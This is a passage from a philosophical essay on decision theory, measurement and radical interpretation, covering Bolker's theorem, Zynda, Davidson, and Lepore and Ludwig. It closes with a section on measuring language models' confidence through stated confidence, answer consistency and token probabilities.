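- U′(X) = (aU(X) + b)/(cU(X) + d).

The numbers a, b, c and d must make ad − bc positive, and cU(X) + d positive for every X. For a tautology T, which is true whatever happens, cU(T) + d must equal 1, so that T keeps its probability of 1. If c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the origin and unit of the utility scale change. Otherwise, the probability of each proposition changes by an amount that depends on how much the person wants it to be true.

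Suppose Nora has applied for a job. She will get a permanent post, a temporary post or nothing, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and utilities of 3, 1 and −1.8. The utility of the tautology is then 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.9 = 0, so d must be 1. If we also take a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, we get these results for everything she could learn about her application:

| What Nora learns | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
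| She has the permanent post | 0.2 | 3 | 0.35 | 1.71 |
| She has one of the posts | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.725 | 1.24 |
| She has the temporary post | 0.3 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.8 |
| Nothing new | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She has the permanent post or nothing | 0.7 | −0.43 | 0.625 | −0.48 |
| She has the temporary post or nothing | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.65 | −0.92 |
| She has nothing | 0.5 | −1.8 | 0.275 | −3.27 |

The utilities fall from the top of the table to the bottom in both columns, so Nora's preferences are the same on both accounts. But rejection is the most likely of the three outcomes under P and the least likely under P′. Nora is therefore a pessimist who could live with rejection according to P and U, but more hopeful and much more afraid of rejection according to P′ and U′.

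A little algebra shows that this is no accident. The difference between U′(X) and U′(Y) is

(ad − bc)(U(X) − U(Y)) / ((cU(X) + d)(cU(Y) + d)).

Everything here except U(X) − U(Y) is positive by assumption, so U′ ranks X above Y whenever U does. P′ and U′ also satisfy Jeffrey's averaging rule. P′(X) is cP(X)U(X) + dP(X), and P′(X)U′(X) is aP(X)U(X) + bP(X). When we join exclusive propositions with "or", their values of P(X) sum to the value for the whole, and so do their values of P(X)U(X). The same is therefore true of P′(X) and P′(X)U′(X).

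Many other sets of numbers would put seven items in this order. Bolker's theorem concerns a much richer set of propositions, in which we can always divide a possibility into smaller ones. For example, we could divide Nora's getting the permanent post by the hour at which she hears about it. With so many propositions, the order fixes the numbers except for the choice of a, b, c and d.

For Nora, cU(X) + 1 stays positive as long as c is between −1/3 and 5/9. If c is 0.5, she assigns rejection a probability of only 5 per cent but a utility of −18.

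Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that preferences can't determine which of two propositions someone thinks more likely. They claim this for any two logically independent propositions, provided that neither one's probability multiplied by its utility is close to 0. In their example, Karla considers two propositions. One is that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and the other is the same except that the snow is in Copenhagen.

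This claim is too strong. If X and Y have the same utility, the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so whichever was more likely stays more likely. If Karla doesn't care which city gets the snow, her preferences determine which city she thinks is more likely to get it. But they may not determine how likely she thinks success is compared with failure, because she cares a great deal whether she succeeds.

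### What would make the probabilities unique

If utilities had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be 0. If c were positive, however small, a bad enough proposition X would make cU(X) + d negative, and so give X a negative probability. If c were negative, a good enough proposition would do the same. So if there were no limit to how good or bad an outcome Nora could imagine, her preferences would determine her probabilities.

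Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have such preferences, and it would be odd if having beliefs required them. Unlimited utilities also lead to the St Petersburg paradox. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads, and the prize has a utility of 2 if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the game has infinite expected utility, and someone who maximises expected utility should give up any ordinary good to play. Some philosophers take this to show that unlimited utilities are irrational.

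The other way to fix the probabilities is to use evidence about confidence that doesn't come from preferences. Suppose we know that Nora thinks she is as likely to get a post as to get nothing. The transformation gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.5 + 0.9c and 0.5 − 0.9c, which are equal only if c is 0. If we knew only that she thinks rejection is more likely than a temporary post, we could still limit c to values below 1/6.

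Joyce (1999) proved a general result of this kind by adding a separate relation of comparative confidence to Jeffrey's theory. If someone's preferences and comparisons of confidence both meet the right conditions, exactly one probability function fits both. *Measurement of Subjective Probability* distinguishes epistemic approaches to measuring belief from decision-theoretic ones, and Joyce's solution seems to draw on both approaches.

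Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter who starts with only physical facts can't use this solution. She might be able to observe Nora's choices, but she can't observe that Nora is more confident of one thing than another. They argue that she also can't rely on the principle of charity, which would tell her to ascribe beliefs that fit Nora's evidence, because she would first have to know how Nora interprets that evidence and what Nora believed before getting it.

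They find the same difficulty with Richard Bradley's proposal, which makes the probabilities unique by including preferences among conditionals. Someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but it is hard to see what choice would reveal her preference between the two conditionals.

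These objections are strong against anyone who hopes to deduce beliefs and desires from choices before using other evidence, but weaker against an interpreter who considers all the evidence at once. If the university rejects Nora and she seems astonished, this supports the hypothesis that she was hopeful. The interpreter has to make assumptions about how surprise works and what Nora had read about her chances, but interpreting Nora's choices already required assumptions about rationality. The further evidence may still leave more than one interpretation.

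### Zynda's argument

So far we have assumed that credences are probabilities. Lyle Zynda questioned this in 2000. Let p be the probability function that fits someone's preferences, and define b(E) = 9p(E) + 1 for every event E. Certainty then gets 10 and impossibility gets 1. These numbers are not probabilities, because they don't add up as probabilities do. For a fair coin, heads and tails each get 5.5, but "heads or tails" gets 10 rather than 11.

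If we replace each probability p with b = 9p + 1, we can still predict the same choices by changing the rule for evaluating acts. Instead of multiplying each utility by p, we multiply it by b and subtract the utility from the result. A bet that is worth 4 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 = 2. Under the new rule, it gets 5.5 × 4 − 4 = 18. The new rule multiplies the value of every act by nine, so it ranks acts in the same order.

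Zynda's argument is then:

1. If p and the usual rule fit someone's preferences, b and the new rule fit them equally well.
2. p is a probability function and b is not.
3. So her preferences don't show that her degrees of belief are probabilities.

One response is to say that p and b describe the same degrees of belief on different scales. Zynda thought that anyone who says this must treat as real only what all such representations share, namely the order of the agent's confidence. We could then say that she thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it is twice as likely.

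Alan Hájek gave what he called a "flat-footed" reply to the suggestion that choosing between p and b is a matter of convention. He said that the axioms of probability standardly define the view that rational credences are probabilities, and that b breaks those axioms. But *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* points out that the axioms apply to functions, and credences are states of a person. If b is just another way of writing down the credences that p describes, we can't infer anything about the person from the fact that b breaks the axioms.

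The paper offers a test for whether two such descriptions are equivalent. The test assumes that credences and utilities are real, separate states that together cause preferences, and it requires a translation between the descriptions to preserve this structure. Each credence number in one description must correspond to exactly one credence number in the other, and the same goes for utilities. Both descriptions must also allow any permitted credences to be combined with any permitted utilities, and corresponding combinations must produce matching preferences.

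Zynda's b passes the test, because 9x + 1 translates every probability x into a value of b without changing the utilities. We can also keep more than the order of the probabilities. One event is twice as likely as another if its value of b − 1 is twice as large. Ratios of b differ from ratios of p, just as ratios differ between additive and multiplicative scales for the lengths of rods, because what a number means depends on the format it is in.

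A's and B's numbers fail the test. A gives an accurate reply a utility of 1 in both states, while B gives it 4 in one state and 0.25 in the other. No rule can translate 1 as both 4 and 0.25. The two descriptions of Nora fail too. Getting a post and getting nothing each have a probability of 0.5 under P, but 0.725 and 0.275 under P′. So if Nora's credences are real states, there is a real difference between her being hopeful and her being pessimistic, even if none of her preferences among these propositions would reveal it.

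The test treats risk in a similar way. Some decision theories allow a person to give unlikely gains more or less weight than their probability. Suppose Smith is 50 per cent confident of winning a bet and gives this chance its full weight. Jones is about 71 per cent confident of winning the same bet, but he is cautious and squares his credences before using them. Since 0.71 squared is about 0.5, they will make the same choices about the bet. On the usual interpretation, they are still in different states of mind. According to the paper, we could instead treat Jones's confidence and caution as two components of what the simpler theory calls credence. Even then, his 71 per cent would describe only part of what Smith's 50 per cent describes.

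The paper calls the view that credences are only a convenient summary of preferences "constructivism". A constructivist will not accept this test, because she thinks all these descriptions, including both accounts of Nora, are equivalent. She thinks it makes sense to ask whether Nora is really hopeful only if the question is about some other preference of Nora's.

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that representing someone as having certain credences is not enough to show that she has them. We can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank clerk, but it isn't one. They also argue that if Sherlock Holmes acquired Moriarty's credences and utilities but kept his own preferences, a representation theorem would still assign him his old credences. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* likewise points out that a theorem can yield a unique probability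 function without guaranteeing that the function measures the person's confidence.

An interpretationist can answer that a person has a credence if the best interpretation assigns it to them, so the story about Holmes makes no sense. But this answer requires people to fit decision theory reasonably well, and Meacham and Weisberg give evidence that they often don't. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they value the feeling of a bargain, but if we adjust the utilities whenever somebody makes a surprising choice, the claim that people maximise expected utility becomes trivial.

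### Are belief and desire artefacts?

Mitchell Green's *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement* (1999) considers two systems of ascription that both capture everything empirically significant about a person's thought and speech. If they are related like two scales of weight, only what they have in common is real and, as Matthews also argued, a belief need not be a relation to a proposition. Green goes further by contrasting decision theory with ordinary belief-desire psychology, and argues that if the analogy with measurement is appropriate, belief and desire are themselves artefacts of the system of ascription.

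In Nora's case, multiplying each probability by the corresponding utility gives 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9 on both accounts. The accounts divide these products differently, one treating her as more confident and the other as caring more. If only preferences mattered, we might conclude that Nora has a single kind of state, and that the distinction between how likely she thinks something is and how much she wants it comes from our notation.

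But the two accounts share more than the products. They agree about the relative likelihood of equally desirable propositions, and both use a probability and a utility. We would need a further argument to show that we could describe Nora equally well without anything that plays the part of belief. The reply to Zynda also applies here. Two descriptions can express the same fact in different formats, so a fact may be real even if no single feature of the numbers appears in both.

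Green's conclusion also depends on how much the rival systems have to capture. Meacham and Weisberg, following David Christensen, note that beliefs are connected with anger, fear, perception and memory as well as with preference. Someone may know that a cockroach is harmless and still leave the room rather than touch it. Beliefs also usually respond to evidence in a way that desires don't. If Nora reads that the university has received 400 applications, she will probably become less confident, though she may want the post as much as ever. An adequate system has to record such differences, so it can no longer divide the products arbitrarily. Belief and desire would be artefacts only if we could draw the line between them differently and still account for these connections and differences.

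### Davidson's unified theory and Dresner's alternative

Jeffrey's theory tells us how to assign numbers to propositions, but an interpreter doesn't know at first which propositions a speaker's sentences express. Davidson tried to solve both problems together. He replaced Jeffrey's propositions with sentences that the interpreter doesn't yet understand:

1. The interpreter observes which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true.
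2. From the pattern of these preferences, she identifies a word or construction that means "not both". Logicians call it the Sheffer stroke, and we can define "not", "and" and "or" in terms of it.
3. She uses Bolker's theorem to work out how probable and how desirable the speaker finds each sentence.
4. She assigns meanings that make the sentences the speaker holds true largely true.

An interpreter can identify a logical word before understanding any others. Suppose a speaker joins sentences with an unknown word, written "|". If it means "not both", then "s|s" means "not s", and "s|(s|s)" is a tautology whatever s means. She learns nothing from a tautology, so she should be indifferent among all sentences of this form. She should also never rank both "s" and "s|s" above them, because the utility of a tautology is an average of the utilities of a sentence and its negation. The interpreter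 can check both predictions without knowing what any sentence is about.

In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson wanted to show how an interpreter could find out about belief, desire and meaning from evidence that doesn't presuppose detailed knowledge of any of them. He denied that we can analyse any one of the three in terms of the other two, or reduce them to something behavioural, such as choices, or something neurological.

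One problem with the method is that when a speaker chooses one sentence over another, it isn't obvious how the interpreter can tell whether she wants the chosen sentence to be true or thinks that it is. Another, which Włodek Rabinowicz pointed out, is that Bolker's theorem requires more propositions than any language has sentences.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that the freedom in choosing probabilities affects the meanings an interpreter assigns. Suppose that Nora holds a sentence true when she gives it a probability above 0.6. She then holds "I will get one of the posts" true according to P′, which gives it a probability of 0.725, but not according to P, which gives it 0.5. An interpreter who looks for meanings that make the sentences Nora holds true actually true will start from different sentences in the two cases, and may assign different meanings to her words. So we can no longer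 assume that a change of scale leaves the rest of the interpretation unchanged.

Dresner, who had earlier treated propositions as a measure of sentences, thought Davidson's unified account failed. In *Decision theory, propositional measurement, and unified interpretation* (2014), Dresner asks how the numbers that decision theorists assign to attitudes relate to the propositions that other philosophers assign to them. The paper proposes a single measurement-theoretic account of what sentences mean, what people think and how they act, combining the representational theory of measurement with Savage's decision theory instead of Jeffrey's.

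Savage's theory is a natural choice for this purpose because its events are sets of states, which can also serve as propositions. We could therefore use the same set as the meaning of a sentence and the content of a belief, and assign it a number to represent how confident the believer is.

But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the states, acts and consequences in Savage's theory are the theorist's constructions, and may not match how the person divides up the possibilities. If she doesn't distinguish the states that the theorist does, he may assign her propositions she never considers. And Savage's probabilities are unique only if utilities don't vary with the state, so a theorist who relies on them still needs a reason to reject B's claim that the model cares more about accuracy when the essay is good.

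## Whether equally good interpretations can all be true

Davidson thought that several equally good interpretations of a speaker could all be true, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same air temperature can be. Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig deny this in *Donald Davidson: Meaning, Truth, Language, and Reality* (2005). They argue that two such interpretations may contradict each other, and that the comparison with measurement can't remove the contradiction.

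### Rabbits and squirrels

Suppose that two theories fit everything a speaker says and does. On one, his sentence "Alpha is a gavagai" means that Alpha is a rabbit, and on the other it means that Alpha is a squirrel. Gross quotes Lepore and Ludwig's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If both theories are correct, the sentence means in his language that Alpha is a rabbit, and it also means that Alpha is a squirrel.
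2. If a sentence means that p and also means that q, then "p" and "q" have the same meaning.
3. The interpreter knows that "Alpha is a rabbit" and "Alpha is a squirrel" have different meanings in English.
4. So at least one of the theories is wrong.

A second version, which Davidson credited to the philosopher Ian Hacking, uses only truth conditions. If the sentence is true if and only if Alpha is a rabbit, and also true if and only if Alpha is a squirrel, then Alpha is a rabbit if and only if Alpha is a squirrel. But Alpha is a rabbit and not a squirrel. This version works only where the two theories give a sentence different truth values, so it doesn't apply to the permutation of references that Davidson took from Quine.

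Ludwig explains how such a tie could arise. Many things in the surroundings will correlate with the speaker's holding a sentence true. When a rabbit runs past, for example, light from the rabbit also reaches the speaker's eyes. To the interpreter these are different states of affairs, so theories based on them give the speaker's sentence different meanings, and she can't tell from the evidence which theory is right. The tie therefore looks to her like underdetermination. Ludwig thinks we should take this appearance seriously, because Davidson himself treated the interpreter's position as the basic one for understanding language.

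### Can a language be richer than itself?

Ludwig considers one defense of Davidson. When we measure temperature, we use only some of the features of numbers. Similarly, the interpreter's language may draw distinctions that the speaker's doesn't, and the two theories may differ only in those distinctions. But radical interpretation is supposed to work for any speaker, including one whose language is as rich as the interpreter's. If both speak English, for example, the interpreter's language can't draw distinctions that the speaker's lacks, so this defense doesn't apply.

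Rogonyan's *Measuring the Mental* answers that Davidson doesn't seem to have said anywhere that the speaker's language is poorer. Davidson compared the speaker's mental states with temperatures, not the speaker's language. English may contain far more sentences than we need to describe one of the speaker's beliefs. It doesn't follow that the speaker has fewer sentences than we do, since he could describe his own belief in just as many ways.

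Gross asks why a measuring structure has to be richer than what it measures. We may be free to choose a scale because the thing measured is symmetrical. If a fence runs forever in both directions with evenly spaced posts, two surveyors can each number the posts from west to east with the integers. The integers and the posts match one to one and in the same order, so neither structure is richer as far as order goes. The surveyors can still choose different posts as number 0, because the fence looks the same from every post. Mathematicians call this kind of symmetry an automorphism, a rearrangement of a structure that preserves all its relations.

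So the argument about richness isn't decisive. But Davidson would still have to show that a symmetry of this kind relates the two theories of "gavagai", which is much harder than renumbering fence posts. If we read "gavagai" as "squirrel" and change nothing else, the speaker will seem to believe that squirrels have long ears and live in burrows. We would have to reinterpret "ears" and "burrows" too, and then everything else he says about ears and burrows.

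### Relative to a language

Davidson replied to Hacking that a theory of truth is always a theory for some language. On one theory, the sentence is true in a first language if and only if Alpha is a rabbit. On the other, it is true in a second language if and only if Alpha is a squirrel. These claims don't conflict, just as "Gift" can mean poison in German and a present in English without contradiction. He thought the mistake was to assume that an utterance belongs to only one language. We can assign it to either, as long as we adjust what else we say about the speaker.

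This makes truth and reference relative to a language, but it does not make what exists relative to one. Rabbits, for example, exist whichever language we assign to the speaker. Bennett (1985) notes that Davidson agreed with Quine that reference is indeterminate but denied that we must therefore relativise ontology, the account of what exists.

Lepore and Ludwig object that if both theories correctly describe the speaker's language, then his language is identical to each of two different languages, which is impossible. Gross replies that this misses Davidson's point. If languages differ whenever their sentences have different truth conditions, and the truth conditions of the speaker's sentences are indeterminate, then it is indeterminate which language he speaks, and no single language is "the" language of the speaker. Lepore and Ludwig also suggest stating the theories without mentioning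 languages, by saying that a sentence is true for this speaker at this time. Gross accepts that Davidson would then have to find something else to relativise the theories to.

A more basic problem is that relativising removes contradictions too easily. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a child has measles. We could write "measles₁" for the first doctor's word and "measles₂" for the second's, and their statements would no longer contradict each other. But one would still expect a rash and the other wouldn't. The labels "Celsius" and "Fahrenheit" are harmless only because a formula connects the two scales. So Davidson's reply shows only that two interpretations might both be true. To show that they are, we would need something that connects them as the formula connects the scales.

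### Leo's scarf

Davidson's example of the word "green" is a harder test. Suppose Leo points to a scarf that the interpreter would call blue, though of a shade near the green end of blue, and says "That's green". She can interpret him in two ways:

- "Green" means green in Leo's language, and he has a false belief about the scarf.
- "Green" means green or blueish in Leo's language, and his belief is true. ("Blueish" here means blue towards the green end.)

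In practice, she would look for more evidence. If Leo calls the scarf blue when he sees it in daylight, the lighting in the shop probably misled him. If he calls everything of that shade green in any light, his word is probably broader than hers. For the example to show indeterminacy, all such evidence would have to fit both interpretations equally well. Rogonyan explains why Quine and Davidson thought this could happen. People make mistakes about colours and also use colour words differently, but there is no sharp line between the two. If Leo sees the shade just as we do and insists that it is green, it is hard to say whether he is wrong about which shades are green or means something different by "green".

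*On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* distinguishes this indeterminacy of truth from the indeterminacy of reference, and the 1995 paper concludes that both have an equivalent in the theory of measurement. A similar case is a thermometer that reads 2 in melting ice and 102 in boiling water. We can describe it as a Celsius thermometer that reads two degrees too high, or as an accurate thermometer on a scale whose zero is two degrees lower. Every reading is wrong on the first description and right on the second, but the two descriptions agree about how hot the water is. Normally we would find out which scale the maker intended, but this doesn't help with Leo, because his intentions are among the things we are trying to interpret.

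Leo may seem able to settle the question himself, since he knows what he means. Lepore and Ludwig argue that a rational agent generally knows his own thoughts without inferring them from his behaviour. So there can be a perspective on Leo's thoughts other than the interpreter's, from which one of her interpretations may be right and the other wrong.

Gross accepts that Leo has this special knowledge but denies that the conclusion follows. Leo also knows without looking that his arm is bent, while other people have to look, but the bend he knows about is the same one they can see. Suppose he says, "By 'green' I mean green, not green or blueish." As with "Rome", the interpreter can accept this on either interpretation, because reinterpreting his word also reinterprets his explanation. On the broad interpretation, she also has to reinterpret "blueish". Otherwise "green" and "green or blueish"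 would cover the same things for Leo, and he would not be drawing a contrast. Gross thinks Davidson needed to say more about such statements of what a word does not mean.

Davidson would suspect that anyone still unconvinced is assuming that Leo grasps the object we use to identify his belief. As Davies pointed out, a measurement theorist need not accept that assumption. But the rabbit argument relies on what the interpreter knows about "rabbit" and "squirrel" in her own language, not on what Leo grasps. Gross therefore concludes that Lepore and Ludwig have no separate objection from first-person knowledge, only the objection that two incompatible theories can't both be true.

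Gross suggests another way ordinary people might do better than a radical interpreter. If Leo grew up next door to us, we assume that he speaks our language, and we are usually right. If we know that he does, and we know what "green" means in our language, we can infer what he means by it. A radical interpreter isn't allowed to start from this assumption. The assumption is in question in Leo's case, but for many words it isn't.

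### What the interpretations have in common

Piers Rawling asks what stays the same when we change from one interpretation to another. When we change from feet to metres, the objects and their order of length stay the same. But one interpretation may describe a state as the belief that p while another describes it as the belief that q, and a belief on one interpretation may have no counterpart on the other. Suppose a castaway moves his hand across his neck. One interpretation treats the movement as a signal and explains it by what he wants to tell us. Another treats it as mere scratching and explains it with far fewer beliefs and desires, or none. Rawling concludes that interpretations have to agree only about behavioural dispositions, which we can describe without mentioning beliefs, such as the castaway's tendency to move his hand in certain circumstances.

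Davidson held that many interpretations fit all the evidence, and that there is nothing more to beliefs than what interpretation can discover. Rawling thinks these claims together imply that there are no beliefs. But radical interpretation relies on the principle of charity, which requires the speaker to have beliefs, most of them true. Rawling concludes that if Davidson was right about indeterminacy, radical interpretation is impossible.

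If acceptable interpretations differ in some respect, then on Davidson's view there is no fact about that respect. It doesn't follow that there is no fact about anything. Temperature scales assign zero to different temperatures, but boiling water is hotter than ice on all of them. Perhaps every acceptable interpretation of Leo includes the belief that there is a scarf in front of him, in which case Davidson can say that Leo really does believe it. Rawling would have to show that the interpretations have no beliefs in common, and an ambiguous hand movement isn't enough to show that.

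In reply to Rawling, Ludwig says that beliefs can be real even if interpretations differ in the content they assign, because different sentences might keep track of the same belief. Variation in content alone is therefore not a problem, but he finds the example of the signal more worrying. If one interpretation treats a state as a belief and another doesn't treat it as an attitude, there is no fixed set of beliefs to keep track of, and Ludwig doesn't see how Davidson could rule this out. He thinks the principle of charity could survive, since we could require each interpretation to make most of the speaker's beliefs true without assuming that every interpretation attributes the same beliefs. But Davidson would then seem committed to the instrumentalist view of beliefs that he rejected.

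### What each argument needs

Even if two interpretations fit all the evidence, it may still be that only one of them is true, in which case the evidence merely underdetermines the choice between them. To conclude that the choice is indeterminate, we need the further premise that there are no facts beyond the evidence that could settle it. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, identifies this step in the argument about reference. Quine and Davidson show that people's use of language is compatible with endlessly many assignments of reference, then add that only use determines reference. Only together do these claims imply that there is no fact about what our words refer to.

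Quine defended the premise by pointing to how people learn to speak. In a passage quoted in Lepore and Ludwig's overview of Davidson, he says that others teach us by connecting sentences with stimulation that we share. As long as this connection holds, what goes on inside us can vary without affecting communication. This is a good reason to think that we can learn meanings from public evidence, but less clearly a reason to think that the evidence available to a radical interpreter, who knows nothing about the speaker's psychology, is all there is.

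Ludwig makes a similar point by distinguishing two claims that might be meant by calling language public. The stronger is that any speaker could in principle interpret any other in any surroundings, and the weaker is only that every speaker could be correctly interpreted by someone somewhere. Davidson needs the stronger claim, but Ludwig thinks the evidence supports only the weaker one. If Ludwig is right, an interpreter may also have to assume that the speaker's psychology resembles her own. That assumption could help her choose between some equally good interpretations of a person, but it is much less secure for a language model.

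The arguments rely on different assumptions. The rabbit argument assumes only that the two theories are incompatible. If it succeeds, at least one of them is false, and the tie was a case of underdetermination. Davidson's reply about languages requires indeterminacy. If some further fact made Leo a speaker of the language in which "green" has its usual meaning, a theory of the other language could be true without being a theory of Leo. Rawling's argument requires both the tie and the premise that the evidence exhausts the facts.

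Rogonyan accuses Lepore, Ludwig and Rawling of confusing indeterminacy with underdetermination, because they assume from the start that only one theory can be true. This is a fair criticism of the argument from Leo's self-knowledge, which Gross also says begs the question. But it is less fair to the rabbit argument, which gives a reason to think the two theories can't both be true.

Gross himself uses the word "drink" to challenge the premise about evidence. On one theory, English has two nouns spelled this way, one for anything people drink and one for alcohol. On another, it has only the first, and when someone says "I need a drink" and gestures towards the bar, we work out from the situation that she wants alcohol. Even if what people say fits both theories, researchers could still investigate whether someone can lose one use of the word and keep the other. They could also record listeners'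 brain activity and look for the N400, a dip after about 400 milliseconds that occurs when a sentence is harder to put together, as with metaphors. Davidson limited his interpreter to what she could observe without instruments. If instruments settled which theory of "drink" is right, the tie between the two theories would have been mere underdetermination. Gross doubts that instruments could settle the case of "green" as easily.

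### A test for notational variants

Quine discussed the same problem for theories in general. In "On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World" (1975), he imagined exchanging the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new version contradicts the old one, even though only the words have changed. He proposed that two formulations express the same theory if they have the same observable consequences and we can reinterpret the predicates of one so that it becomes logically equivalent to the other.

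Logicians have a related idea, definitional equivalence. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if each can define the other's basic terms and they become logically equivalent once we add the definitions. For example, suppose one person describes our rods using only "longer than", and another uses only "at least as long as". The first can define "a is at least as long as b" as "b is not longer than a", and the second can define "a is longer than b" as "b is not at least as long as a". If we translate "a is longer than b" into the second person's terms and back again, we get "it is not the case that a is not longer than b", which is logically equivalent to the original sentence.

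A translation in one direction isn't enough. If we know the order of the towns along a road from west to east, we can work out which towns lie between which. But if we know only which lie between which, we can't recover the order, because the reverse order would fit equally well.

We can combine these ideas with measurement theory into a test for whether two descriptions are notational variants. The test is a reconstruction, and not a procedure that Davidson or Quine laid down:

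1. Name the facts that both descriptions are meant to preserve.
2. Give a systematic rule for translating every claim in the first description into the second, and another for translating back, so that a claim translated there and back still says the same thing.
3. Check that the translations preserve every fact named in step 1.
4. Check that no possible observation would support one description against the other.

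Celsius and Fahrenheit pass, since the conversion formula and its inverse preserve the order of temperatures and the ratios of their differences. The fourth step catches omissions in the first, because if some observation favours one description, we must have left a fact off the list. But passing the fourth step isn't sufficient. The two interpretations of the castaway might predict exactly the same movements and still fail the second step, because one account of him as scratching could correspond to several accounts of him as signalling different messages, and no rule could determine which of them to translate it back into.

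We can turn the first interpretation of Leo into the second by replacing "green" with "green or blueish" and "blue" with "blue but not blueish" wherever it uses those words to describe his meanings and beliefs. Reversing the replacements gives us the first interpretation again. Both interpretations agree about which sentences Leo holds true, which of his beliefs follow from which, and what he will bring if we ask him for a green scarf. On the first, he brings the blueish scarf because he thinks it is green, and on the second, because it is what he calls "green". But they disagree about whether his belief about the scarf is true, so whether they pass the test depends on whether we included the truth of his beliefs in step 1.

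The other examples behave in the same way:

| Descriptions | Facts named in step 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The usual and shadow schemes for "Wilt" | when each sentence is true | variants |
| | also what each name refers to | rivals |
| The two interpretations of Leo | which sentences he holds true, what follows from what, what he does | variants |
| | also which of his beliefs are true | rivals |
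| The two accounts of Nora's job application | her preferences | variants |
| | also how confident she is of each outcome | rivals |

### Who chooses the facts?

This looks like the relativism that the comparison with measurement was supposed to remove. Interpreters A and B could make their accounts of the model count as variants of each other by agreeing that the only fact to preserve is that it praised one essay. They could make the accounts count as rivals by also requiring them to preserve what the model really thought of the essay, and we would learn little from either verdict.

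Whether two interpretations count as variants or rivals depends on which facts a translation between them must preserve. But two interpreters who agree on a list of facts should reach the same verdict, whatever they each think of Leo, because anyone can check a translation. A translation that preserves every fact on a list also preserves every fact on any part of it, so adding facts can turn variants into rivals but never rivals into variants. If there were a complete list of the facts about Leo, the verdict on that list would be final, and interpreters could only argue about which facts there are.

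We sometimes have good reasons for adding a fact. Physicists added absolute zero to the facts about temperature because they had discovered it, not because they preferred one scale. We could look for similar reasons in Leo's case. People usually correct their mistakes when they learn more, so if "Leo is mistaken" states a separate fact, we might expect it to affect what he does when we show him a colour chart. He might say "I was wrong" or "Oh, you call that blue". Either reply would be evidence, although the interpreter would have to interpret it too.

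Suppose that nothing Leo would ever say or do, and nothing in his brain, favoured either interpretation. Davidson would see no reason to keep "Leo is mistaken" on the list unless we also say which interpretation we are using. Lepore and Ludwig would keep it because they think the interpreter's own words "green" and "green or blueish" already express different claims about what Leo believes. The test can't settle this disagreement because the two sides disagree about its first step.

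## Interpretations of AI models drawn from behaviour

Davidson's dispute with Lepore and Ludwig over Leo is hard to settle because nothing Leo could say or do favours either interpretation. People who interpret language models rarely have this problem because they can run the same model thousands of times and change one thing in the prompt each time. Researchers use such experiments to attribute credences, goals and motives to models. When two attributions differ, we can use the four-step test for notational variants to check whether they conflict.

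### Three ways to measure confidence

Suppose we want to know how confident a model is that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine three techniques:

- Stated confidence. We ask the model how confident it is and record the number it writes.
- Consistency. We ask it a hundred times who directed the film. If 95 of the replies name Fincher, we record 95 per cent.
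- Output probabilities. We ask whether Fincher directed the film and record the probability that the network gives to the token "Yes".

Keeling and Street say that researchers generally mean these numbers literally, as measures of a state that helps explain what the model does. They think it is plausible that models have such states, but argue that nobody has shown that any of the techniques measures them.

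Stated confidence depends partly on chance, because the program picks each token at random, weighted by probability. A model that writes "75%" might have written "90%" on another run. The consistency technique deals with this by using many runs, but the result depends on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread over the possible tokens.

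When there are two possible answers, changing the temperature only changes the scale. Raising it from 1 to 2 replaces the odds of each answer with their square root. Odds of 9 to 1 (a probability of 0.9) become 3 to 1 (0.75), and odds of 4 to 1 (0.8) become 2 to 1 (about 0.67). The order stays the same, and squaring the new odds gives back the old ones.

With more possible answers, this no longer works. Suppose one question has two answers with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has one answer with a probability of 0.6 and forty others with 0.01 each. At a temperature of 2, the first question's answers stay at 0.5, but the second question's most probable answer falls to about 0.16. The model now seems surer about the first question than the second, rather than the reverse. No formula for converting the scores could produce this result, since it would have to turn 0.6 into 0.16 here and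 into 0.55 for a question with only two answers. We could still convert the complete list of probabilities, but researchers usually report only the score.

Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all the tokens instead of only the most likely ones. Even then, they say, we have no account of why the frequency of a model's answers should reliably reflect its credences.

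Output probabilities have a different problem because they belong to tokens rather than propositions. A model can agree that Fincher directed *Fight Club* by writing "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely". We could add up the probabilities of these tokens, but the model might also write "probably", and it is unclear how to combine a 70 per cent probability of "Yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably". The figures also change if we ask "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead of "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" A measure of credence in a proposition should give the same result for both questions, just as a rod should have the same length whichever end we measure from.

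### When the scores put answers in a different order

If two confidence scores measured the same thing on different scales, they would rank a model's answers in the same order, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit put days in the same order of warmth. Suppose one technique scores an answer about films at 0.9 and an answer about chemistry at 0.6, while another scores them at 0.4 and 0.7. No increasing function turns 0.9 into 0.4 and 0.6 into 0.7, so the two sets of scores can't differ only in scale.

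In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared models' stated confidence in their answers with the token probabilities of the same answers. They used five small open models and four sets of questions, with 734 to 1,155 questions for each of the 20 combinations. The models gave each answer with a probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer fixed and calculated its token score, an average of the probabilities of its tokens, in several contexts, including after the bare question and after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

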